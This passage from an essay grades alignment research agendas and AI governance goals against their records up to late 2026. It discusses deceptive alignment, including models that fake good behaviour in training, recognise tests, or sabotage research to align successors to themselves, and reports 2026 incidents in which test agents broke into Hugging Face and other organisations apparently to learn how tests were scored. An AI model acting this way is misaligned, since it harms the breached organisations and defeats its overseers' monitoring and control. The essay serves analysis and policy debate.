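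There is some evidence that the field drifted away from the classic alignment problems. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) reports that more than 100 people were already working on evaluations, which measure what a model can do. Its entry on evaluations lists the classic problems they could help with as "none; a barometer for risk". Measuring risk is useful, but it does not reduce the risk.

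However, Arb Research lists three times as many people in reverse engineering as in pragmatic interpretability, even though reverse engineering is more ambitious. The work on safeguards and RLHF isn't necessarily a distraction either, because companies need it regardless of progress on the harder problems. Wentworth's account would be more convincing if the share of researchers working on the hard problems kept falling as the field grew, but the two annual reviews are too rough to measure this.

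None of the four explanations covers the whole record. Intrinsic difficulty fits best because it accounts for the setbacks in ELK, debate and robustness, while short staffing, timing and drift each explain only some of them. Drift probably made things worse. Short staffing may have too, but the evidence for that is weaker than the field's fundraisers tend to suggest.

### What the five agendas leave out

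The five agendas are an unrepresentative sample of alignment research. They all had ambitious goals, which makes them suitable for comparing promises with results but also more likely to fail. The methods that companies use every day came largely from outside these agendas, though often from the same people.

RLHF is the most important of them. In 2017 Christiano, Leike and colleagues set out to teach AI systems behaviour that people can recognise but can't write down as a formula. They did it with human feedback on less than 1 per cent of what the systems did. By the standard applied to the five agendas, that goal is *reached*. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI then trained GPT-3 this way, and their raters preferred the largest trained version to the original 85 per cent of the time. On tasks that required answers from a supplied text, the trained models made things up 21 per cent of the time,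 compared with 41 per cent for the original. They showed no significant improvement on tests of social bias.

This made language models usable by ordinary people, and no other alignment method has affected so many. Success of this kind has a drawback, because a model that does what its users intend will also do so for users with bad intentions. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) said that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", though the company judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. (A system card is the safety report that a company publishes with a model.)

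Training on written principles replaces many of the human ratings. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had a model criticise its own answers against a principle from a list, rewrite them, and learn from the rewritten versions. They also had a model choose the better of two answers according to the principles, and used its choices to train the reward model. The method depends on the model having already learned from human text what words such as "harmless" mean. Supervision takes less human work, but people still have to judge whether the result is what they wanted.

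Pre-release audits are partly a by-product of the agendas. Investigators look for hidden goals, deception and sabotage, using probes and steering vectors from interpretability research. Much of the questioning is now automated: one model invents situations for the model being tested, and a third scores the tested model's behaviour. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models. Audits have found real problems, but a model that recognises a test can pass it without being safe, as tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed.

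### Is the hard part over?

Some researchers think these methods are nearly enough. Transformer reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his job in AI safety in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. A month later David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent. The new estimate applies even if alignment makes no further progress.

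Garriga-Alonso mainly argues that people can fail at alignment many times and learn from it. He expects no single new model to gain a decisive advantage, because models need enormous capital, improve fairly slowly during training, and have so far advanced in small steps. Each aligned model can then help supervise the next, which is only slightly smarter. He compares this to a proof by induction and thinks existing models have already established the first case.

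Jan Leike, who now leads alignment science at Anthropic, also believes that safeguards can develop step by step along with the models. But he told Transformer that researchers were still working "on easy mode", because models weren't "really superhuman yet". He thinks the problem can be solved but hasn't been yet. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned, said that basic methods of scalable oversight had worked better than he expected, but he expects much to break down once models are far beyond human ability.

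In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tries to find flaws in the company's alignment methods, agrees that current models are quite well aligned. But he worries about models that pursue long-term goals. Such a model has a reason to behave well during training whatever its goals are, because behaving badly would lead its developers to change them. Once it behaves well for this reason, training on results can't correct its goals, since its results already look good.

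A misaligned model could also lead to a takeover without being capable of one itself. AI companies will probably use each model to help build the next, so a model could sabotage that research and align its successor to itself, leaving the takeover to a more capable system. Each model would then pass its misalignment to the next, by the same induction that Garriga-Alonso describes for alignment.

Garriga-Alonso replied that most *possible* agents might behave like this, but training doesn't pick agents at random. It starts from human text, which makes goodness easy for a model to learn. Developers can also monitor more than results, for instance by using probes and reading the model's written reasoning. Hubinger hopes this is right, and he gives each of his scenarios a less than even chance of ending in catastrophe. But he expects companies to train models hard on long tasks that reward gaining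 resources and avoiding interruption. He also thinks sabotage could need so little reasoning that none of it would appear in what the model writes.

They also disagree about whether the gap between one model and the next is growing. Hubinger thinks it is, because the length of the tasks that models can complete is growing exponentially. Another researcher answered that the same data form a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and that a general index of capability has risen at a roughly constant rate. The important question is whether the older model can still catch the newer one's mistakes, and choosing a unit won't answer it. Engels and colleagues found that in games, the weaker model did this less often as the gap in ability widened, but this is only a hint about research.

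### The incidents of 2026

These arguments predate the summer of 2026, when AI agents acted on other organisations' systems without authorisation. In July, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, August 2026). They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

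Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). Anthropic then announced that its models had breached three organisations during tests it had set up wrongly, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).

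In September OpenAI shelved the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

The UK's AI Security Institute had measured something similar in the earlier GPT-6 Astra. In a simulation with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off, a pre-release version attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, did so in 6.3 per cent (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, September 2026). The newer model did worse in this test, but two models are too few to show a trend.

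People noticed these failures, and OpenAI held back a model because of them. This gives optimists a fair point, since it is the learning from mistakes that Garriga-Alonso described. But the learning came late. Anthropic's audits had missed the problem before release, and OpenAI traced the attack to its agents only after the victim had gone public. The attack was also easier to recognise as a failure than the cases that worry Hubinger, in which people would look at what the AI did and approve it. Anyone who reads the record can see that breaking into another company's systems was wrong.

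### What good behaviour leaves untested

Most people who use a language model find that it does roughly what they ask, and this is good evidence about the tasks they use it for. It is much weaker evidence about tasks whose results they couldn't check. Suppose people can check a share q of a model's work, and the model does acceptably on a fraction a of that work and a fraction b of the rest. Its true record is

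$$qa + (1-q)b$$

but people can observe only a. If q is 99 per cent and a is 99.9 per cent, the true record lies between 98.9 and 99.9 per cent whatever b is, so b hardly matters. If more capable models take on work that people can't evaluate and q falls to 50 per cent, the same excellent score is compatible with a true record anywhere from about 50 to almost 100 per cent.

Optimists expect models to behave about as well on work people can't check as on work they can. They may be right, because a model that has learned to be honest on easy questions may be honest in general. The agendas' founders wanted a way to find out whether a model is honest on the hard ones too, and RLHF can't provide one because its training signal comes from people who can't check the work.

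Researchers can use sandwiching to imitate the problem of supervising a system that no human can check. They choose a task that a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts, have ordinary people supervise the model with help from AI, and then have experts grade the result. Garriga-Alonso finds the results encouraging. But the experiment needs experts who can tell whether the supervision worked, and there would be none for a system that no human can check.

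## What has AI governance achieved against its own goals?

Governments can set rules for the companies that build AI models even when nobody can check the models' work. AI governance covers those rules, along with the standards, institutions and agreements that shape how people develop and use AI. Dated documents record five of its goals, so this section can grade them on the same four-grade scale as the technical agendas.

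The stage a law has reached also matters. A legislature can adopt a law years before it takes effect, and a regulator can then fail to enforce it. Even enforcement proves little unless it changed what some developer did.

### Binding duties for developers

On 30 October 2023, the White House announced an executive order whose stated goal was to "require that developers of the most powerful AI systems share their safety test results" with the government. The order covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and Congress has not replaced it.

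The EU got further, though slowly. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act mostly covered uses such as hiring and policing, and had no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added such rules after ChatGPT appeared, and the Act became law in 2024. Its heaviest duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025 and apply to those that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect them from theft.

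For the first year, the Commission could not punish anyone who ignored these duties. Since 2 August 2026, it can evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market, and fine developers 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when these powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

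The Commission started with its mildest power, formal requests for information. Its AI Office sent the first ones in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as the 29th. Some requests went to developers of very advanced models and covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

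In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had experienced, where these had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter whose supporters, including Stuart Russell, want the Commission to go on to evaluations, removal from the market and fines. They point out that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, which they want the EU to be able to verify. The EU's duties on developers are in force, but the only enforcement on record so far is the Commission's questions.

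In July 2026 the EU also postponed the Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, which will now apply from December 2027 and August 2028, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The delay was a setback for people worried about AI in recruitment, credit scoring or medical devices, but it did not change the duties on the most capable models. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reported that a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December.

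In the United States, the states have done most of the legislating. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to undergo outside audits and be able to shut those models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out large models even when they weren't used in risky settings. A year later he signed the less demanding SB 53, which has required large developers since January 2026 to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. Illinois revived the audit requirement with SB 315, and California has since adopted a process for validating AI auditors, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes.

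Federal politicians could still undo much of this. In February 2026 the White House wrote to Utah's Senate majority leader that a similar bill, by a Republican, was "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

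They then introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and incident reports. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Since the midterm elections, Trahan has been rewriting the bill so that it overrides only weaker state laws, but Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In early December there was still no comprehensive federal law.

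The clearest case of a government changing a developer's conduct came from export controls rather than any of these laws. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals, including its own employees, from accessing two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a licence. Amazon and other companies had reportedly warned that the models were vulnerable to jailbreaks. Anthropic disabled both models worldwide and called the order disproportionate (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*).

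The department lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had "agreed to proactively detect and address security risks associated with the models", according to a letter from the Commerce Secretary (Engadget, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*, 2026, quoting the Financial Times). News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 returned only for vetted American organisations.

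So a government can stop a leading model in days. But this action was an improvised use of trade law, and it gave other developers little idea of what standard they had to meet. The goal of binding duties is *partly reached*, because the EU and several US states have them but the US federal government does not, and nobody has yet shown that they made a developer behave more safely.

### Testing by outsiders

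When the British government launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, it promised to test new types of frontier AI "before and after they are released". The US government announced its own institute the same month, which by July 2024 had issued guidelines on preventing the misuse of advanced models (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions*, 2024). Both governments dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025.

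The testing does happen, and it is substantive. The British institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, and the results were probably unwelcome to OpenAI. Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to give early versions of their models to the American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

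Access still depends on the developers' consent in both countries. In June 2026 Trump ordered officials to draw up a framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that they finished it by the 1 August deadline, but that the White House would not say whether it would publish it. If the framework stays private, outsiders can't tell what a review covers or what would follow a bad result.

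In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei suggested closer inspection by outside evaluators working inside the companies. Anthropic committed to this, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it, according to the news agency ANI. Evaluators who can watch a model's training are harder to fool than those who test only the finished product, which matters now that models can recognise tests. But the arrangement is voluntary, so a company can end the evaluators' access.

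Anthropic has since drafted a federal bill that would require outside review of the largest developers. Evaluators would have to report an imminent risk of the listed kinds to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department could then ask a federal judge to halt the model, but only if the danger was foreseeable, imminent, and large enough to cost over $1 billion or to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. None of the incidents disclosed so far did harm on that scale, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Because the threshold applies to risk, a court could in principle act before such harm occurred, but it would need convincing evidence of the risk.

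The goal of independent testing has been *partly reached*. Governments test some of the most capable models before release, but in Britain and the United States they can't require it, and a bad result doesn't oblige anyone to act.

### Promises to stop

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy tied each level of dangerous capability to safety measures, and Anthropic said this implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the measures fell behind. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies also promised to set their own danger thresholds and not to "develop or deploy" a model at all if they could not keep its risks below them.

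In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy to drop the pledge, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A serious argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. But competitors were likely to be close behind when a model became dangerous, so the new policy removes the pledge in the situation where it would have been hardest to keep.

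OpenAI's thresholds had some effect. Its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, allowed further development only of models whose risk stayed below "critical" once safeguards were in place. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the critical level in cybersecurity, and it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, 2026). In September it confirmed the critical rating but released Astra with the most dangerous abilities restricted to a small group. The release may well fit the 2023 wording, which takes safeguards into account, but OpenAI itself decides whether those safeguards are good enough.

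The newest promises are in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for all AI.) The companies agreed to four layers of control: monitoring of models in training and in use, an internal team to check the monitoring, an external auditor, and a board committee to oversee all three. None of the four commits a company to stop. The accord is voluntary, and Crowell & Moring note that, under its text, turning the steps into law may make sense only "over time".

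Trump called the accord "morally binding". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of a new AI task force, is responsible for giving it practical meaning. According to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), Clayton told CNBC that the task force's first meeting, in October, set out a path for putting the accord into practice. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reported that he has also said the public wants the government to be "the cop on the beat", and that the task force is considering mandatory incident reports. Its recommendations are due around 1 February 2027.

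Anthropic's 2023 pledge is *withdrawn or replaced*.

### A pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and it wanted governments to impose one if the companies refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk, who founded xAI that same year. No leading company paused, and no government imposed a pause.

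The pauses that did happen came three years later, after the incidents of summer 2026. OpenAI stopped one kind of training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold until the 28th, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September OpenAI announced a broader halt to work involving tool use on its most capable models, and said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards (Associated Press, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, 2026).

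These halts show that a leading company can stop training and survive, which some people had doubted. But they fall well short of the 2023 request, because each company chose what to stop and when to start again, outsiders could not verify the halts, and competitors carried on.

A joint slowdown would also carry an antitrust risk. Plaintiffs have already sued over AI companies' alleged coordination to "pace" development. A law could remove that risk by making the slowdown compulsory. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to pause advanced AI development until Congress sets up a federal safety agency, but it has not passed. The 2023 goal is *not reached but still pursued*.

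### An international agreement

Governments have found it much easier to agree that advanced AI poses a danger than on what to do about it. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, recognised that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement. The Council of Europe's binding treaty on AI, opened for signature in 2024, protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law but does not limit how capable or autonomous a model may become.

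The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which more than 200 prominent people published in September 2025, states the goal most exactly. It calls for governments to agree "by the end of 2026" on things that AI must never do, with robust enforcement. That deadline is less than a month away.

The nearest thing to progress is between the United States and China. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI, with the next exchange due by November (Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), and to set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other. But the two governments used different names for the dialogue, which is a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" in Washington's text and an "AI Dialogue" in Beijing's (both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com (2026), *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*).

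Before Trump met Xi Jinping again in Shenzhen on 19 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). At the summit, they promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain the technology (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

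An incident channel doesn't limit what anyone may build, though it could be valuable in a crisis, and arms control sometimes begins with one. The EU is pressing for a global pact through the G7, the G20 and the UN, and Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, so the goal is *not reached but still pursued*.

### The case for pessimism

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues wrote that existing governance initiatives "lack the mechanisms and institutions to prevent misuse and recklessness" and barely dealt with autonomous systems. They were arguing for stronger institutions, not predicting that nobody would build them.

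David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) contains a more general argument for pessimism. A new technology is easy to control before anyone knows what harm it will do, but by the time the harm is obvious, too many people depend on it. The AI Act fits this pattern well. The 2021 proposal was written for the AI of the day, and lawmakers had to add general-purpose models halfway through. The Commission could not fine the developers of those models until more than five years after it proposed the Act. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, who wrote the Utah bill, said in December, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." He was arguing against a freeze on state laws, but his point applies equally to slow legislatures.

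Competition is the other main reason for pessimism. If a slowdown needs six companies to keep their word, and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that all six will is only 53 per cent. In practice the chances aren't independent, because one company's defection gives the others a reason to follow, and Anthropic's new policy openly allows for this.

The best reply to Collingridge is that the harm has become visible while governments can still act. In one exit poll after the November midterms, 56 per cent of American voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and members of both parties have formed an AI safety caucus. Companies want federal rules too, although Anthropic's draft would override some state laws and leave most agencies unable to suspend a model.

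Public concern may still not be enough to pass a strong federal law. Democrats will hold 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House, and overriding a presidential veto takes 67 and 290 votes if every member votes. Such a law therefore needs either Trump's signature or the votes of at least 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives.

The pessimists have been right so far to doubt that there would be a pause or an international agreement. But they underestimated the chances of binding law, since developers of the most capable models now have legal duties in the EU that did not exist when the 2023 letter appeared.

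| Goal | Result by early December 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Binding duties for developers of the most capable models (White House, 2023) | In force in the EU and some US states; EU enforcement consists of information requests so far; US federal order revoked | Partly reached |
| Independent testing before and after release (UK government, 2023) | Government institutes test some leading models, with the developers' consent | Partly reached |
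| Company commitments to stop at danger thresholds (Anthropic, 2023) | Anthropic dropped its pledge in February 2026; the White House accord contains no promise to stop | Withdrawn or replaced |
| A pause of at least six months (Future of Life Institute, 2023) | No general pause; temporary, partial halts by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 | Not reached but still pursued |
| An international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 (*Global Call for AI Red Lines*, 2025) | A US-China dialogue and an agreed incident channel, but no shared limits | Not reached but still pursued |

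## Does the record justify the same pessimism about alignment research as about AI governance?

None of the five governance goals earned the top grade, and none of the five alignment agendas has reached its final aim. Yet people who write off governance because of its record don't always write off alignment research because of its own. Someone who finds this inconsistent could argue as follows:

1. AI governance has fallen short of its stated goals.
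2. So people should expect little of it.
3. The alignment agendas have fallen short of their stated goals too.
4. So people should expect equally little of them.

Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, made an early version of this complaint, but for the opposite conclusion. In her experience, people worried about extinction would spend 15 years on a nearly impossible technical problem but dismiss slowing AI down as unrealistic. She objected to holding the two to "such different standards of ambition", and wanted people to be more ambitious about slowing AI, not less ambitious about alignment. If a poor record is no reason to abandon alignment research, it is no reason to abandon governance either.

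The alignment agendas also had more ambitious final goals than governance did. They aimed for complete solutions, such as a list of every feature in a model, whereas several of the governance goals are only steps, such as testing models before release. Comparing those steps with the agendas' milestones is fairer and makes alignment look better, because researchers reached several milestones in full. But they chose those milestones themselves and needed almost no one's permission to reach them.

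### Five failures or one?

Steps 2 and 4 both move from a past record to future prospects. Laplace's rule of succession shows how little a short record can support. Suppose we know nothing about a success rate p, so that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. After n failures and no successes, the chance that the next try succeeds is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 p\,(1-p)^n\,dp}{\int_0^1 (1-p)^n\,dp} = \frac{1}{n+2}$$

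By Laplace's rule of succession, five independent failures give the next agenda a 1/7 chance of success, or about 14 per cent. But several of the setbacks came from the same difficulty of separating what is true from what a supervisor would believe. If all five agendas had failed for one shared reason, they would count as a single failure, and the estimate would be 1/3. Even after five independent failures, the rule leaves a 5 per cent chance that the true success rate is above 39 per cent.

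This illustrates the inference and is not a forecast. The rule gives a first attempt a 50 per cent chance, which is far too generous for a problem as hard as alignment. It also counts unfinished work as failure, although researchers are still pursuing most of the agendas' goals. The same arithmetic applies to governance, where several of the disappointments had shared causes, such as competition between companies and a change of US president.

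A commenter on MIRI's strategy update made the point about small samples without the mathematics, estimating that perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever developed an original approach to alignment, many of them with similar backgrounds. Physicists in the late 1800s spent decades looking for the ether because nearly all of them accepted the same mistaken idea of absolute rest, and progress came quickly once Einstein dropped it. That is a good reason not to call alignment hopeless, but not much reason to expect success, because people who pick examples from the history of science remember the problems that were solved.

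Others thought the record was poor because hardly anyone had tried. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a 2023 essay, harshly criticized existing research but expressed confidence that the problem was solvable, and called for an effort "that matches the gravity of the challenge". The number of technical safety researchers has since roughly doubled, but the problem the essay singled out, supervising superhuman systems, is still unsolved. Doubling a very small field is a weak test of what a large effort could do, but the result doesn't support the essay's optimism.

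### Do partial results last?

Alignment research seems to have an advantage over governance because later researchers can build on proven theorems, whereas a president can revoke an executive order, as Trump did with Biden's order on AI. But a method can stop working even if the paper about it is still correct. For example, Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour became much less informative once Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognise them.

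Suppose a field adds g useful results a year and loses a fraction d of its existing stock. The stock stops growing when gains equal losses, at

$$K = \frac{g}{d}$$

If a field produces ten new results a year, it levels off at 100 usable results when it loses 10 per cent of them each year, and at 20 when it loses 50 per cent. Nobody has measured the loss rate for alignment methods, which depends mostly on how much new models differ from old ones, or for laws and institutions, where it depends on elections, courts and lobbying.

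Governance may be more durable than the revoked order suggests. *Have we already lost?*, a series of three posts from April 2026, listed the collapse of several policies among its reasons for pessimism, but it also pointed out that most government AI institutes and company safety teams from 2024 still existed and that many had grown. The EU's duties on developers are set in law, which is harder to undo than an order one person can revoke.

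The same series acknowledged that improvised alignment methods had kept working for longer than some people had expected as models became more capable. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak similarly thought alignment was still improving, even though models had already passed the level at which human supervision alone could keep them safe. He attributed this partly to models showing little sign of collusion, which meant they could monitor each other. Four months later, about 700 OpenAI agents joined the same attack on Hugging Face. This makes Barak's reassurance look weaker, though it doesn't prove that the agents would cover for each other when monitored.

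### How much is half a success worth?

Grace suspected that people who worry about AI tend to treat small quantities as zero. They conclude that a delay is useless if nobody can stop AI forever, and that a regulation is worthless if it would miss one dangerous project. For many purposes, she is right that this is a bad habit. A rule that makes most developers report incidents is useful even if one of them lies. A classifier that stops most jailbreaks is useful too, because most people who try them are not very determined.

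Partial success is worth much less when something is searching for the cases it doesn't cover, as the planner in the diamond vault does, or when someone can gain an advantage from those cases. For example, a pause that binds five companies may just let a sixth take the lead.

The value of a delay depends on its length and on what people do with it. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends that the US and Chinese governments postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group does not predict that this will happen, but thinks it plausible enough to aim for. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano thought that even a four-year delay, following dramatic evidence of danger, would be very challenging and less likely than not.

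Whether a delay lasts four years or ten could matter a great deal. If alignment is 10 to 20 per cent done, which is the guess in the essay *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, and effort keeps growing at 21 per cent a year, researchers would finish between about 2035 and 2039. A four-year delay starting in 2030 would end in 2034, just too early, while a ten-year delay would end in 2040, just late enough. These dates rest on guesses about progress and about when superintelligence will arrive, so they show only that a delay can be useful and still be too short.

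Barak called society's lack of preparation the worst news in AI safety and perhaps the best argument for a pause. But he considered a pause infeasible and wasn't confident that governments would use the time well. Christiano also expected any extra months or years to be chaotic, with people spending most of their attention on immediate threats, so he wanted researchers to do as much of the thinking as possible beforehand.

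### What people can see

Governance usually fails in public, as when a president revokes an order or a company drops a pledge. Its successes are harder to see because nobody reports a disaster that a rule prevented. Grace collected examples of restraint that people rarely think of as restraint, including the moratorium that early genetic engineers imposed on themselves and the near-absence of human cloning. She also listed the US regulator's ban on human trials of strep A vaccines, which lasted from the 1970s to the 2000s even though the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. The ban shows that governments can hold back a valuable technology for decades, and that doing so can be a terrible mistake.

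Alignment has the opposite problem. Researchers find out within hours that a method scores badly on a benchmark, and if ARC fails, Christiano sees a significant probability of finding out within 6 to 12 months. But developers would mistake the most dangerous failure for an improvement. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano shares Hubinger's worry about a model that behaves well in every test for the sake of its own long-term goals.

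So the two records are probably biased in opposite directions. Governance may have prevented harm that nobody can count, while some apparent progress in alignment may not be real. This is some reason to discount good news about alignment more heavily than bad news about governance, although nobody knows by how much. A simpler explanation for an absence of disasters is that current models can't yet cause the worst ones.

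### Are institutions the main problem?

Some of the failures in the two records are connected, although steps 1 and 3 of the argument treat the records as separate. A regulator can't enforce a danger threshold without a test that detects when a model has crossed it, and a good safety method achieves little if developers are free to ignore it. *Have we already lost?* describes a plan from 2024 that depended on both governance and technical work. Companies would promise to stop at dangerous capabilities, relying on evaluations to show when their models had reached them. AI systems would then use the time gained to help solve the remaining technical problems.

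However, Anthropic said it dropped its pledge to pause because of its position relative to competitors, so better evaluations alone might not have preserved the pledge. Governance failures can also hold back alignment research, as happened inside OpenAI. The company reportedly kept its superalignment team short of computing power, and no outsider could hold it to its pledge.

Stephen Casper, in *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge*, argued in March 2025 that institutions are the main problem. He wrote that alignment is enough for safety only if the people in control of AI are reliably responsible and no catastrophe comes from the wider system. He compared AI with nuclear technology. Reactors and bombs do what their users want, but the danger of nuclear war persists because of institutions. He also argued that better alignment could make things worse by speeding up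 AI development and making models more useful to malicious people. Casper wanted the field to concentrate on government capacity, transparency and preparation for disasters.

The nuclear comparison works well for misuse but badly for loss of control, because an AI system, unlike a bomb, could learn to recognise an inspection and might have a reason to prevent people from dismantling it. When challenged in the comments, Casper said people were more likely than not already good enough at alignment. The incidents of 2026 count against this, although his side can reply that they resulted from the companies' failure to follow ordinary safety practice and contain their tests properly.

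Steven Byrnes, who works on technical alignment, replied that the world could avoid extinction from superintelligence in two ways. Either nobody ever builds it, or people work out adequate safety practices and make sure that everyone relevant follows them. He considered all of these very hard. He thought neglecting safety practices because some people might ignore them made as little sense as refusing to invent high-security laboratories because some virologists work in less secure ones.

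Byrnes gave no numbers, but his reply has a simple structure. Let h be the chance that nobody builds superintelligence. If somebody does build it, let b be the chance that adequate practices exist by then, and c the chance that everyone relevant follows them if they exist. The chance of avoiding extinction is then

$$h + (1-h)\,bc$$

if nothing else can save or doom us. Take h to be 10 per cent. Raising b from 30 to 60 per cent adds about 8 percentage points when c is 30 per cent, and about 16 when c is 60 per cent. Pessimism about whether companies will follow safety practices therefore makes alignment research less valuable, not more. Someone who gives up on governance can't simply put all their hope in research, unless they expect the companies to adopt its results voluntarily.

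Another commenter thought the institutional problems Casper described would last a few decades at most, because systems much smarter than people could solve most coordination problems. Casper replied that people can easily use this kind of view to justify harmful actions. The commenter's argument also requires aligned systems to exist first, so it can't help with governing the companies trying to build them.

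### Which side do the pessimists trust more?

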